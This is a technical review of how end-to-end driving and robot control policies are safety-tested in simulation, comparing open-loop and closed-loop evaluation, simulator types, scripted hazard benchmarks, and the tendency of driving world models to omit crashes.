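# Adversarial testing of end-to-end driving and robot control policies

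## What end-to-end policies are and how a safety test is built

An end-to-end policy is a learned model that maps sensor input, and sometimes an instruction, directly to a planned path or to motor commands. Such models already drive passengers in London, where the British developer Wayve (2026) and the ride-hailing company Uber had launched supervised autonomous rides by early September 2026. Related models move robot arms that fold clothes and pack lunch boxes. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the deliberate search for situations in which a policy behaves unsafely. Nobody can tell from a model's millions or billions of parameters what it will do when a child runs into the road, so testers put the policy in that situation and observe how it responds.

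### From camera image to movement

Engineers traditionally built self-driving cars as a chain of separate modules. A perception module finds the objects around the car, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Suppose a car approaches a parked van that hides a pedestrian. In a modular car, testers can give the perception module thousands of labelled images and count the pedestrians it misses. They can also give the planning module a perfect description of the street and check whether it plans to slow down beside the van.

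*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two drawbacks of using a chain of separate modules. A perception module can do well on detection scores that matter little for planning, and each handover between modules discards information from the original sensor stream. End-to-end training instead adjusts the whole model to improve the final driving behaviour.

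KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) documents a small open policy with 68 million parameters, trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, up to three target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. An encoder condenses the two images into 64 blocks of numbers that represent the scene from above. A planner then uses those blocks, the speed and any target points to produce a path. The planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. KE:SAI chose this design because a simpler planner averages the possible paths when several are correct, which at a fork produces a path between the lanes.

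A pure end-to-end policy passes no explicit list of objects and distances between modules, but many end-to-end systems still produce something similar. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if its parts are trained together to improve the final plan, even if it also outputs detected objects or a map. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a middle course, in which the model outputs explicit objects and road elements that other software can check while the car drives. In a later post, Waymo (2026) warned that pure end-to-end models may fail in ways nobody can explain, and described a separate onboard system that monitors every path its driving model proposes. Waymo is defending its own design, but Guan and colleagues agree that a jointly trained model can be harder to debug. They add that such a model may rely on the car's own speed or the route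 signal and make too little use of the camera images. A policy could therefore mark a pedestrian correctly on its internal map and still plan as if the road were clear, so checking the map cannot replace testing the driving.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end policy built on a vision-language model. It takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats the robot model RT-2 as the turning point. RT-2 outputs robot movements as tokens, the units from a fixed vocabulary that language models use to write text. Later designs often add a separate component for movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) pairs a large model in a data centre with a small decoder on the robot. The large model takes the camera images and an instruction such as "fold the dress", and the decoder turns its output into a chunk,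 a short run of motor commands. Each chunk arrives about 250 milliseconds after the image it is based on, and the arm executes 50 commands a second, so roughly a dozen commands are executed before a change in the scene can affect the movement. NVIDIA's driving VLA, *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), joins a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model to a 2.3-billion-parameter "action expert" that produces the car's path.

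### One test, step by step

A test begins with a scenario, which consists of a starting scene and the rules or behaviour of everything in it except the policy under test. In the van example, the scene has a straight street, the van at the kerb, and the ego vehicle (the car the policy drives) 40 metres back at 30 km/h. The pedestrian's one rule is to step into the road when the car is 8 metres away. This is a hazardous scenario because an unsafe outcome is likely unless the policy responds well.

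The simulator renders the images that the car's cameras would record from the starting position, and passes them to the policy with the car's speed and route. The policy returns a path, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then computes the car's motion over a short time step, say a tenth of a second, moves the pedestrian if the rule requires it, and renders new images from the car's new position. The cycle repeats until the car has stopped, passed the van or hit someone. One complete run is called a rollout.

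A program then checks the outcome. It compares the outlines of the car and the pedestrian at every step and records a collision if they overlap. It can also record the speed at impact, the smallest gap between them, or whether the car left the road.

Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, has become the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give its scoring rule in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and, under one of two protocols, 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Under that protocol, a car that finishes the route without hitting anyone but drives too slowly twice scores 49 (0.70 × 0.70 × 100), one point less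 than a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes. Assessing safety therefore requires the list of collisions as well as the score.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The run just described is a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change the scene it sees next. An open-loop test takes fewer resources and is easier to repeat. The tester feeds the policy a recording one moment at a time and compares each output with what the human driver did. The next image always comes from the recording, so the policy's output does not affect it.

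Suppose a human driver recorded the street with the van. She slowed from 30 to 20 km/h over three seconds because she could not see behind the van. A pedestrian stepped out 8 metres ahead, and she stopped in time. Suppose the recording is then used to test a policy that brakes well for pedestrians it can see but has one flaw, which is that it never slows down for a blocked view. While the driver slows, the policy plans to hold its current speed. One second ahead, that plan differs from her real position by less than half a metre. The next frame comes from her car, which is already slower, so the error never grows. By the time the pedestrian appears, the recorded car is doing 20 km/h and the policy correctly plans to brake, so it does well on a measure of distance from the human's path.

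In a closed-loop test no human slows the car for the policy, and the car reaches the van at 30 km/h. If the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 5 metres to stop from 20 km/h and about 10 metres from 30 km/h. The pedestrian is 8 metres away, so the car hits them at roughly 17 km/h.

The car's distance triggers the pedestrian's step, so the policy faces the hazard however it drives. If the simulator instead replayed the pedestrian's recorded timing, the faster car might have passed the van before anyone stepped out, and the test would show a safe drive.

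The flaw in this example resembles one that developers know well. Most recorded driving is uneventful, and a car's current speed is a very good predictor of its speed one second later. KE:SAI describes policies that learn to rely on current speed, maintain it instead of reacting to the scene, and brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

The same distinction between approach and reaction arose in a real collision on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries. Education Week (2026) quoted the company's statement that its system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation that also covers whether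 the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. To examine that caution, a test must let the policy choose its own speed on the approach, because a test that starts when the child becomes visible can examine only the reaction.

Open-loop tests can overstate how well a model drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined this on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a recorded moment, four models planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully under a strict rule. Those four and two others then drove 269 turns in three simulators reconstructed from real driving, and passed 36 percent on average under a more lenient rule. Every moment in NAVSIM lies on or near a human driver's path, so a model's own errors never take it away from that path. When the researchers rotated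 the car by four degrees at the entry to the junction, in the direction that caused each model problems, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed.

Those pass rates also depend on the simulator. One model passed 68 percent of the turns in one simulator and 9 percent in another, and models tended to do best on the benchmark their developers had used. Closed-loop testing exposes failures that tests on recordings miss, but it does not by itself give a failure rate for real roads.

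Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance better than others. Wang and colleagues compared published results for the same driving models on open-loop tests and on Bench2Drive. Across seven models, distance from the human's path had no significant relation to the closed-loop score. NAVSIM's score, which penalises planned collisions and departures from the road and rewards progress, ranked eight models almost as Bench2Drive did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). The sample is small, and the agreement is on the overall driving score. NAVSIM's collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, while its progress component had 0.83. The result supports using NAVSIM to rank models by general driving ability, but gives much weaker support for using it to judge which will avoid hitting pedestrians.

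Wang and colleagues also note that NAVSIM replays other road users as recorded, so they don't react if the car being tested cuts in sharply, whereas in Bench2Drive the driver behind may brake or swerve. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests also don't measure recovery from mistakes.

The gap between open-loop error and real-world success also appears in robots, in a cruder form. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm, and compared their open-loop errors, measured on recorded demonstrations, with the results of 930 real rollouts. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96 percent of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. Recorded demonstrations cannot reveal that failure, because the person demonstrating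 always moved. Part of the ranking is an artefact, since Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of movement than others. But removing the idle seconds at the start of the training demonstrations raised success from 2 runs in 40 to 34 in 70, and the open-loop errors had not predicted this improvement. For another policy, SmolVLA, lower error did go with more success among the runs in which the arm started moving.

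### What a tester can change

A tester can change the physical situation, the instruction or the sensor signal. Changing the physical situation can mean moving a van, sending a pedestrian out earlier or wetting the road. It can also mean moving one object on a table, so that an otherwise harmless instruction to slide a tray to the left could make the robot hit a glass. *EnvTrap* (2026) studies this kind of change for robots. Its adversary rearranges objects without touching the model or its control channels. Human evaluators could accurately identify the hazards in a sample of the scenes, so the information needed to avoid them was visible.

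A safety test can change a policy's instructions without changing the scene. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, includes unsafe, contradictory and ambiguous instructions. A driving policy may receive its instructions as route points, which can also mislead it. KE:SAI reports that policies steer towards a target point even when it lies off the road.

This reference covers tests that change the physical situation or the instruction. It leaves out deliberate tampering with the sensor signal, which is a security problem with its own literature. *ForesightSafety-VLA* groups poor lighting and blocked views under perception, but this reference treats them as part of the physical situation because they are conditions of the world that a camera records faithfully.

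### Why testers produce hazards on purpose

Recorded driving contains many parked vans but very few people stepping out from behind them just as a car arrives. Liu and Feng named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events are rare and can arise from an enormous number of combinations of weather, road layout and behaviour, so most available data contain very little information about them. The van, the pedestrian and the car's speed are each unremarkable, but they are dangerous when they coincide within a second or two. Errors combine in the same way. A perception system that mislabels an object in one frame may do no harm, but the same mistake over several consecutive frames can lead to a crash, and such a sequence is rarer than any single error.

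Liu and Feng observe that the curse of rarity gets worse as cars get safer, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. Waiting for these events on the road is impractical, since estimating safety that way would take hundreds of millions of miles.

Testers also can't simply stage the events. No one may send a child in front of a moving car to see whether it stops, and *Comfortably Stuck* gives safety as the reason closed-loop evaluation of end-to-end driving models stays in simulation. Robot tests often risk damage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a robot's actions can change things irreversibly and that it often gets few chances for trial and error. Even with Cowling's harmless ball, every run took minutes of attention and a manual reset.

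So testers build the hazard in a simulator, where they can repeat the pedestrian's step a thousand times and vary it by centimetres. The simulator then has to be accurate about moments that recordings seldom contain. Liu and Feng warn that errors in simulated behaviour can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is. This problem affects world models most directly. These simulators learn from recordings how a scene will change, so the curse of rarity applies to their training data too.

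## Simulators and scripted hazards for driving policies

A closed-loop test of an end-to-end policy needs new camera images from wherever the policy has driven. Developers produce those images with a game engine, a reconstruction of a recorded street, or a video world model. Each method limits which hazards a test can include.

### Where the camera images come from

*Fail2Drive* (2026) calls CARLA the de facto standard simulator for closed-loop driving research. CARLA runs on a game engine and uses buildings, vehicles and pedestrians that artists have modelled in advance. The tester chooses a map, the weather, and the starting position and behaviour of each road user, and the engine computes images from any camera position. It can also supply lidar (laser distance) and radar readings and the position of every object. Because the whole town exists as 3D geometry, the images stay coherent even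 when the car leaves its expected path.

CARLA's images look artificial, and its artists cannot match the variety of real streets. *Fail2Drive* adds that the common CARLA tests reuse a small set of 3D models. The software also has bugs. In *Bench2Drive*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) manually filtered out clips with broken rendering and scored a route as zero when a policy's odd behaviour crashed the simulator.

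A reconstruction starts from a recording of a real drive. Software fits a 3D model of the street to the recorded images, then renders the street from nearby positions where the camera never was. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores this model in a neural network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, while Gaussian splatting stores it as a large number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. With either, a tester can delete, add or reroute a car. The images closely resemble the real street as long as the simulated car stays near the recorded route. Farther away, the renderer has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) lists the resulting defects as blur, ghosting, missing content and floating shapes.

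Scoring rules can reflect this weakness. AlpaSim, an open simulator from NVIDIA, renders reconstructed streets by default. In a 2026 competition that used it, a run scored zero if the car strayed more than 4 metres sideways from the recorded path, according to *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026). A policy could therefore score zero for swerving wide around an obstacle, even if it hit nothing.

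A world model is a learned model that predicts, often as video, how a scene will change given the actions taken. NVIDIA trained its world model, OmniDreams, on about 21,000 hours of driving. The tester starts a rollout with one camera image, a written description of the weather and light, and a schematic layout showing the lanes and each road user as a box. The model generates the next 8 or 16 frames of video. The policy responds with a path, the simulator moves the car within the layout, and the model generates more frames from the updated layout and its own earlier output.

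Such a model can continue the scene wherever the car goes, and it can render snowfall or a walking pedestrian, which are hard to render with reconstructions. NVIDIA measured realism with the Fréchet video distance, which measures how much a set of videos differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). OmniDreams and NVIDIA's reconstruction software, NuRec, scored about the same near the recorded path. As the car moved away from that path, NuRec's images deteriorated sharply, while those from OmniDreams were much more stable.

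World models accumulate errors because each new stretch of video builds on generated frames. In 20-second rollouts, the distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. The policy also can't replan partway through a batch of frames. In NVIDIA's comparison with NuRec, it planned a new path every 533 milliseconds. At 30 km/h a car covers 4.4 metres in that time, more than half the distance to a pedestrian who steps out 8 metres ahead. Generating the video also takes far more computing power than rendering a reconstruction.

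NVIDIA also checked whether a developer would choose the same policy using OmniDreams as using NuRec. Four policies drove 501 scenes in each simulator and ranked in the same order by total incidents. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, but the evidence is weaker than that because the comparison used NuRec as the stand-in for reality. Three of the four policies were also the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict, and NVIDIA had built the fourth from OmniDreams itself. The comparison counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where the images from both simulators are about equally good.

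In February 2026 Waymo presented a world model adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments. It outputs lidar data as well as camera images, and engineers can control it in three ways:

- **Driving actions:** They can replay an event with different driving, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
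- **Scene layout:** They can change the road, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- **Language:** They can ask in words for snow or nightfall, or for an entirely invented scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion and a truck blocking the road the wrong way round.

Waymo published demonstrations of its model, but no measurements of how accurately the model follows a driving action or how often its outcomes match real ones. Waymo says that reconstructions break down on routes far from the recorded one, and NVIDIA's measurements support this. Waymo also claims that its own model stays realistic on such routes, but the evidence it gives is example clips.

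### Traffic that reacts to the car

A simulator with perfect images can still be wrong about other drivers. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that other road users in the AlpaSim competition replayed their recorded movements, as they do in NAVSIM, so a car behind could not react when the policy braked. This may have affected the results when *GatedVLA* added an automatic emergency brake to its policy. Of 35 scenes that had ended in a collision that was the policy's fault, 9 now earned full marks, but in 11 another car hit the ego vehicle from behind. A real driver might have stopped in some of those 11.

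OmniDreams has the same limit when its layout comes from a recording. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, November 2026), from NVIDIA and the South Korean university KAIST, proposed a model that predicts the traffic itself. The model generates two videos together, the view from the car and a schematic view from above. In the view from above, cars rarely hide one another and a shift of one pixel always means the same distance, so their movements should be easier to learn. The model needs only one camera image to start and can also follow a path that the tester specifies for the ego vehicle.

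In their examples, a following car slows after the ego vehicle cuts in, and a crossing car stops when the ego vehicle fails to yield. For a broader test, the researchers asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos in which the ego vehicle departed from its recorded path. One video in each pair came from BirdDreams and the other from a model trained without the view from above. In 375 judgments, participants found the surrounding traffic more realistic in the BirdDreams video 57 percent of the time and in the other video 24 percent of the time. The rest were ties. Participants reported a missing reaction, such as a failure to brake or yield, in 11 percent of comparisons for BirdDreams and 19 percent for the other model.

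These figures overstate the improvement in reactions, because participants listed faults only in the video they liked less. The comparison model lost more often, so participants listed faults in more of its videos. They reported missing reactions in about 46 percent of the comparisons BirdDreams lost and 33 percent of those the comparison model lost. The preference for BirdDreams seems to come more from having fewer cars that teleport, slide or drive unnaturally than from better reactions. The study also measured what looks plausible to viewers, which may differ from what real drivers would do.

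Keeping the ego vehicle on the specified path also remains difficult. On one set of recordings, the vehicle in BirdDreams videos was on average 3.8 metres from where it should have been, compared with 5.9 metres for an OmniDreams version without the overhead view. Part of that error may come from the software that estimated the car's position from the video, but 3.8 metres is a lot in a scenario that depends on a gap of 8 metres.

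Seo and colleagues show that their model can generate crashes when the ego vehicle leaves others no time to react. In one example, the same starting image and path led to a collision in one rollout and a near miss in another. A tester who uses a world model to predict the traffic therefore loses some control over whether the hazard occurs. Such models may also have an optimism bias, meaning they tend to predict a safe outcome where the real one would be a collision.

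### Scripting the hazard

In a scripted scenario, a person specifies the hazard and its timing. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, has 220 routes covering 44 types of scenario, with five routes for each type. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one scenario, so a failure points to a particular skill. In one type, similar to the parked van example, a pedestrian walks into the lane from behind a parked vehicle. In another, a pedestrian or cyclist waits behind an object and crosses when the ego vehicle comes near.

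Scores on this test have risen quickly. The best policy that Jia and colleagues tested in 2024 had a driving score of 42.91 out of 100. LEAD, a recent policy that uses cameras, lidar and radar, has reached 94.70. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues note that the model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the protocol that penalises slow driving and 73.86 under the one that reports speed separately. The official training data cover the same 44 scenario types as the test, so a high score shows that a policy can handle familiar kinds of hazard in new places and weather.

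### NeuroNCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) scripts hazards inside reconstructions of real streets. The idea comes from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars, whose collision-avoidance tests put a car on course for a crash and record whether it brakes or steers away. The researchers reconstructed 14 recordings from nuScenes, a public set of urban drives, using a NeRF for each. They removed all the moving road users, then put one vehicle back and set it on a collision course with the car being tested. If neither vehicle changes speed or steering, they collide after about four seconds.

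The vehicle appears in one of three scenarios. In the stationary scenario, it stands in the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle can avoid it by braking or steering. In the frontal scenario, it has drifted into the lane from the opposite direction, and the ego vehicle must steer to avoid a collision because braking only softens the impact. In the side scenario, it crosses from a side road, and the ego vehicle can brake or turn slightly to pass ahead of it. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the vehicle's position, angle and speed.

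A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is 4 × (1 − *v*<sub>i</sub>/*v*<sub>r</sub>), with a minimum of zero, where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the impact speed and *v*<sub>r</sub> is what the impact speed would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. For example, a car that would have hit a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h but brakes to 10 km/h before the impact scores 3.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested two end-to-end policies, UniAD and VAD, which also output the objects they detect. UniAD normally includes a correction step that pushes the planned path away from those objects, and the researchers tested both policies with and without such a step. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that uses the same detections: drive straight at constant speed, and brake if an object is less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

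| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |
| Simple rule, VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 68.7 |
| UniAD without correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD without correction | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

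The planning failure is clearest in the stationary scenarios, where VAD hit a vehicle standing in its lane in 96 percent of runs, while a simple rule using VAD's own detections hit it in 6 percent. VAD had located the obstacle and still planned a path into it. The cause is less clear in the side scenarios, where VAD detected the crossing vehicle only 64 percent of the time at distances of 15 to 25 metres, partly because its detection range to either side is 15 metres.

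The correction step helped, but it moved each point of the path separately, without accounting for the path as a whole. In some runs it steered the car into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

Poor images could have caused some of these failures, so the researchers tested the models on both real and rendered images of the original recordings. UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on the real images and 0.489 on the rendered ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. That comparison used the recorded camera positions, where a reconstruction works best. The high detection rates for the stationary vehicle in the edited scenes are better evidence that the images were good enough.

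Newer policies do better but still crash often. *PrismAD* (2026) reports collision rates of 59 to 66 percent for several VLAs and 44.1 percent for its own best policy, the lowest average in its comparison. That policy crashed in 75 percent of frontal scenarios. Comparisons between papers need care because *PrismAD* lists a collision rate of 93.9 percent for the SparseDrive policy, while *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports 52.7 percent for the pretrained version.

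Ljungbergh and colleagues call passing NeuroNCAP a necessary but not sufficient condition for good driving. Their renderer can't handle rain or pedestrians, whose bodies change shape, so the test can't include the pedestrian behind the van. The simulated ego vehicle has no brake delay and never skids, and the other vehicle follows its path whatever the ego vehicle does.

### Work zones and hidden pedestrians

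Pedestrians are easy to add in CARLA. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, June 2026) extended Bench2Drive with 100 routes containing everyday hazards: 75 pass through work zones, 10 involve jaywalking, and 15 hide a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user behind a vehicle or building. The paper tested LEAD and SimLingo, a small camera-only VLA, without training them further.

| | LEAD | SimLingo |
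|---|---|---|
| Driving score, Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score, Safe2Drive | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Routes with a collision, Safe2Drive | 43% | 45% |
| SafeDriving Score, Safe2Drive | 11.85 | 15.27 |

Both tests use Bench2Drive's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. The drop shows that a near-perfect result on Bench2Drive does not carry over to common hazards outside its list, even in towns where the policies were trained. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity, because the new routes may also be harder, and Sahu and colleagues give no result for a human or a rule-based driver on them.

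*Fail2Drive* separates these explanations better. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the test, describes it as 100 pairs of CARLA routes with the same road, traffic and goal. One route in each pair has a standard scenario and the other has an unfamiliar change, such as an animal crossing or a fully blocked road. The difference in score within a pair measures the effect of that change.

The Safe2Drive average also makes it hard to tell different kinds of failure apart. Work zones dominate the result because they make up three quarters of the routes. SimLingo scored 33.29 on them but 69.71 on the routes with hidden road users. LEAD got stuck on 33 of the 100 routes, which lowers its score but is less dangerous than hitting someone. Results for the smaller categories also need caution. On the 15 routes with hidden road users, SimLingo has a success rate of 80 percent and a collision rate of 40 percent,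 which can't both be right if a successful route is one without infractions, as in Bench2Drive.

Sahu and colleagues designed the SafeDriving Score to capture what the driving score misses. It adds penalties for hitting cones or barrels, drifting within the lane and failing to slow down before a collision. These penalties lower LEAD's score only from 39.95 to 36.88. Multiplying by a comfort score of 0.321 then lowers it to 11.85. The comfort score is the share of short driving segments in which acceleration, turning and jerkiness all stayed within set limits. Most of the drop therefore reflects rough driving, which may include braking hard to avoid hitting a child.

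One run shows why the details matter more than the average. A child runs across the road on a stormy night and is visible to SimLingo's camera for 0.65 seconds before the car hits them at 35.9 km/h. At that speed, the car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds but would need about 13 metres to stop with the brakes assumed in the van example. SimLingo could not have stopped in time once the child was visible, so any avoidable mistake was its speed on the approach. LEAD had 1.2 seconds, alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h.

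### Hazards from a written prompt

Writing scenarios by hand is slow. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to create them from a sentence such as "A white car is driving directly ahead of our vehicle". One model draws the object and another converts the drawing to 3D. A language model chooses a plausible size, and a vision-language model plots the object's path from a camera image and a top view of the scene. The simulator inserts the object into a street reconstructed with Gaussian splatting. A video model repairs blur and badly fitted objects before the images reach the policy.

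The resulting test has 300 scenarios of eight types, based on 47 nuScenes recordings. The average collision rates of UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive range from 85.0 to 87.6 percent. These differences are too small to establish which policy is safest with only 300 scenarios. Collision rates vary much more between scenario types. DiffusionDrive crashed in 57 percent of scenarios of the easiest type and in every scenario of the hardest.

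Li and colleagues also propose a score that depends on what the car hits. A run without a collision scores 100. Otherwise the score is 100/(1 + *k* × *s* × *v*), where *k* is a weight for the type of object, *s* is its volume and *v* is the ego vehicle's speed. A fast collision rightly scores lower than a slow one. But if *k* is the same for all pedestrians, hitting a child oddly lowers the score less than hitting an adult at the same speed, because the child is smaller.

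The published measurements support the claim that the repair step improves the images. It reduced the statistical difference between these images and real ones, on a standard measure, from 78.0 to 48.5. The measurements are weaker evidence that the generated hazards resemble those on real roads.

### Hazards that nobody wrote

Prompts save the work of building a scenario, but someone still has to think of it. This also applies to Waymo's language control, which can generate an elephant on request. NeuroNCAP's 100 runs per scenario vary the other vehicle's position, angle and speed, but only within ranges its designers chose. Safe2Drive does not yet penalize a policy for driving past a school bus as children get off, though Sahu and colleagues plan to add school buses with their stop arms out and more encounters with emergency vehicles.

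Combinations of hazards are even harder to list. A tester may script a parked van, low sun and a cyclist overtaking from behind in three separate scenarios without trying all three together. An automatic search can look for dangerous combinations more thoroughly than a person can, but it can vary only what its designers allow, so it will miss crashes involving a cyclist if the scenario has no cyclist and the search cannot add one.

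## Whether driving world models favour safe endings

The recordings used to train driving world models contain almost no crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started several of these models moments before real crashes and counted how often the crash appeared in the generated video. Two of the models usually generated video without the crash.

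### Why recordings teach the wrong ending

Part of the cause is the curse of rarity. Liu and Feng write that in safety-critical perception data, ordinary examples often outnumber the important ones by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods handle ratios below about a thousand to one. Rarity alone would make a model's predictions of dangerous situations unreliable, but the errors could be towards either safe or unsafe endings.

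The Wisconsin researchers say that survivorship bias pushes the errors towards safety. Recorded drives do contain risky moments, such as a cyclist swerving into the lane, but the driver or safety operator nearly always resolves them. A model trained on these drives therefore learns what follows danger only from encounters that everyone survived.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 pedestrians stepping out just ahead of a car, and the driver braked in time on 998 occasions. A model trained on that footage learns that the gap stops closing after a pedestrian appears. Testing a bad policy requires the model to simulate a car that doesn't brake, which the footage almost never shows. If the policy's path continues at 30 km/h with a pedestrian 8 metres ahead, the model can still produce a video that resembles its training data by slowing the car, moving the pedestrian or leaving the pedestrian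 out. Robot simulators that learn from successful demonstrations have the same problem.

Driving data also lack the behaviour that leads up to a crash. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected about 144 crashes from roughly 1,000 surveillance videos and labelled the behaviour of 385 of the people and vehicles involved. The most common unsafe behaviour, recorded 83 times, was carrying on without reacting. They note that large motion datasets don't represent such lapses.

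### A test on 100 real crashes

The Wisconsin test uses MM-AU, a public collection of accident videos filmed from inside vehicles. The researchers chose 100 videos in which the filming car was in the crash, and started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. At each starting point, each world model received one camera image and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. It generated 25 frames of video from these inputs.

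Collision recall is the share of actual collisions that the model also shows. Missing a collision is more excusable when the model predicts from two seconds before impact, when the other driver might still brake, than from half a second before, when the outcome is nearly fixed.

The researchers compared two research models, Vista and GEM, with their own "neutral world model", trained partly on accident videos. They also ran all three on ordinary driving to measure the false collision rate, the share of collision-free clips for which a model shows a collision.

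| | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision recall, 0.5 s before impact (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collision rate, ordinary MM-AU clips (50) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collision rate, nuScenes clips (100) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

With 100 scenes, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 5 to 16 percent for Vista, 7 to 20 for GEM and 78 to 91 for the neutral model, so chance can't explain the gap. Recall for Vista and GEM improved as the starting point moved closer to the impact, but it stayed low throughout.

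The ordinary MM-AU clips look like the accident videos, so a model that had merely learned to associate this kind of footage with crashes would show crashes there too. The neutral model showed a crash in 4 of the 50 clips, so it does respond to the situation on the road. With only 50 clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent.

### How the crash disappeared

For each video that began half a second before impact and showed no collision, the researchers noted why. Most often, for both Vista and GEM, the ego vehicle left the path the researchers had supplied, for example by slowing or stopping short. In other videos the gap never closed, because the other vehicle kept pace with the ego vehicle or the scene froze or degraded. These two faults account for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the remaining videos without a collision, the other road user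 changed speed or direction, or faded from view.

In one real crash, a van crossed in front of the filming car. In Vista's video the van vanished, and in GEM's the filming car stopped. In another crash, the filming car ran into the back of the vehicle ahead. In Vista's video the lead vehicle matched the filming car's speed, and in GEM's it accelerated away.

The ego vehicle leaving its requested path is an especially misleading fault, because the simulator brakes when the policy did not. A policy that planned to continue at 30 km/h is then credited with stopping. Testers can check for this by estimating the car's position from the video and comparing it with the requested path, as Seo and colleagues did for BirdDreams.

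A model can also fail to generate collisions without having learned any preference for safety. Two objects collide only if they reach the same place at the same moment, so most errors in their motion prevent the collision. Vista follows requested paths loosely, even in ordinary driving. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) compared the motion in generated videos with the requested path on recordings from Waymo. The error was 1.89 for Vista, 0.86 for their own model and 0.58 for real footage. Some crashes may therefore be missing because the model follows paths poorly. The two explanations overlap, though, since a model that has never trained on dangerous paths is likely to follow them badly.

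### Training on accident videos

The researchers built the neutral model from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. They trained it on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show a crash. After they repeated clips with turns to balance the driving, crashes made up 41 percent of the training samples, a far higher share than in real driving.

They also changed the training objective. Normal training gives equal weight to errors everywhere in the image, so the road and buildings dominate, while a pedestrian who matters far more covers only a small area. The new objective gives each location the weight

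*W* = 1 + *q*<sub>t</sub> × *A*

where *A* is larger in the areas covered by boxes around other road users, and *q*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the model has box information for that frame and 0 if it doesn't. The background keeps its normal weight of 1, so the model can still learn to draw ordinary streets.

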